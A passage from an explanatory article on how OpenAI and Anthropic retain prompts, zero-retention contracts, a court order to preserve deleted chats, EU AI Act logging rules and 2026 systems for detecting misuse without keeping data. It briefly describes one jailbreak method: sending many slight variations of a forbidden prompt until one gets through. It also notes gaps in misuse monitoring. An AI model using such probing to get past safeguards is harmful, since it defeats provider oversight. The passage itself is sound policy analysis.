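| OpenAI's developer interface | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; none for the content of approved zero-retention customers |
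| Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days for prompts and responses | Longer during a safety investigation or if the law requires it; a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers |

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this only to customers it approves, and only for some functions. Its interface for hosted agents is not eligible, and OpenAI keeps the stored state of those agents until someone deletes it. Even for zero-retention customers, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

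Anthropic changed its policy on 9 June 2026 to require data retention for its covered models, which include Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models with a substantial step up in capability and a higher risk if misused. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic conceded that the rule would be "unpopular with customers" but called it essential, according to a risk report cited in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

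Keeping logs for thirty days is long enough to handle the shop's complaint about declined cards, because the shop can complain the same afternoon. The platform could then preserve one session and let the other 9,999 expire. But thirty days is too short for some payments that went through on stolen cards. If the card's owner disputes the payment after 40 days, the provider will already have deleted the conversation.

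### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT and most use of the developer interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention agreements.

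OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the judge approved the change in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already saved. The judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

Hardly any of the people who wrote those chats had anything to do with the lawsuit, but for more than four months, pressing "delete" did not erase their chats as OpenAI had promised. Zero-retention customers avoided this because OpenAI had never stored their data. That is the best argument for zero-retention contracts, since a court order can override a promise to delete data later.

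### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law, by contrast, will require some companies to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A July 2026 amendment postponed this requirement. According to Zhao, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

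An agent that buys shoes probably doesn't count as high-risk, while one that screens job applicants would. Even where the logging duty applies, it covers events and doesn't necessarily require storing whole conversations, so an operator can keep logs for six months and still delete prompts within 30 days.

Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a dispute, as Zhao points out. Some of the detail will come from technical standards such as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), which defines common requirements for AI event logs and is planned for publication in June 2027.

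### Zero retention and later tracing

If the agent platform has a zero-retention contract with its model provider, a canary search at the provider will find nothing. Any remaining copy of the conversation is with the platform. Two systems announced in 2026 try to preserve some ability to detect misuse under zero retention.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its conversations on its own infrastructure, where OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the data on its own servers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. In both versions, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can investigate the details and choose whether to share them. According to Convective's *What Zero Data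 Retention Actually Buys You*, OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under its own keys, while automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen logins. The customer's staff review whatever the systems flag. Anthropic planned to phase this in from autumn 2026, and in the meantime it offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models.

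Both designs ease the conflict for a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's login, because the bank has the evidence and a reason to look at it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls OpenAI's approach feasible but hard to verify, and notes that it is not meant as a forensic record. Gogia says zero retention moves the work of investigating elsewhere but does not eliminate it.

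The platform therefore holds the evidence the shop needs, and has to be willing to search it. Neither announcement describes a way for an outside victim to request a search, and neither gives detection rates. The designs are weakest when the customer is the culprit. A reseller like those that Anthropic accused of supplying accounts for copying Claude would receive the warnings about its own traffic and hold the records. OpenAI could still cut off the reseller based on the category and severity it receives, but without seeing what the reseller had done.

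Keyed digests could restore some of the ability to trace requests that is lost under zero retention. The platform or the model provider would delete the text at once and keep only the time, a pseudonym and a digest of each outgoing request for six months. If the owner of a stolen card disputed a payment after 40 days, the shop could send the digest of that request to the platform or provider, which could then find the account. This would not work for a semantic canary, or if any byte of the request had changed in transit. Whoever holds the key could also test guesses about what someone sent, so the key would need the same custodians as the log.
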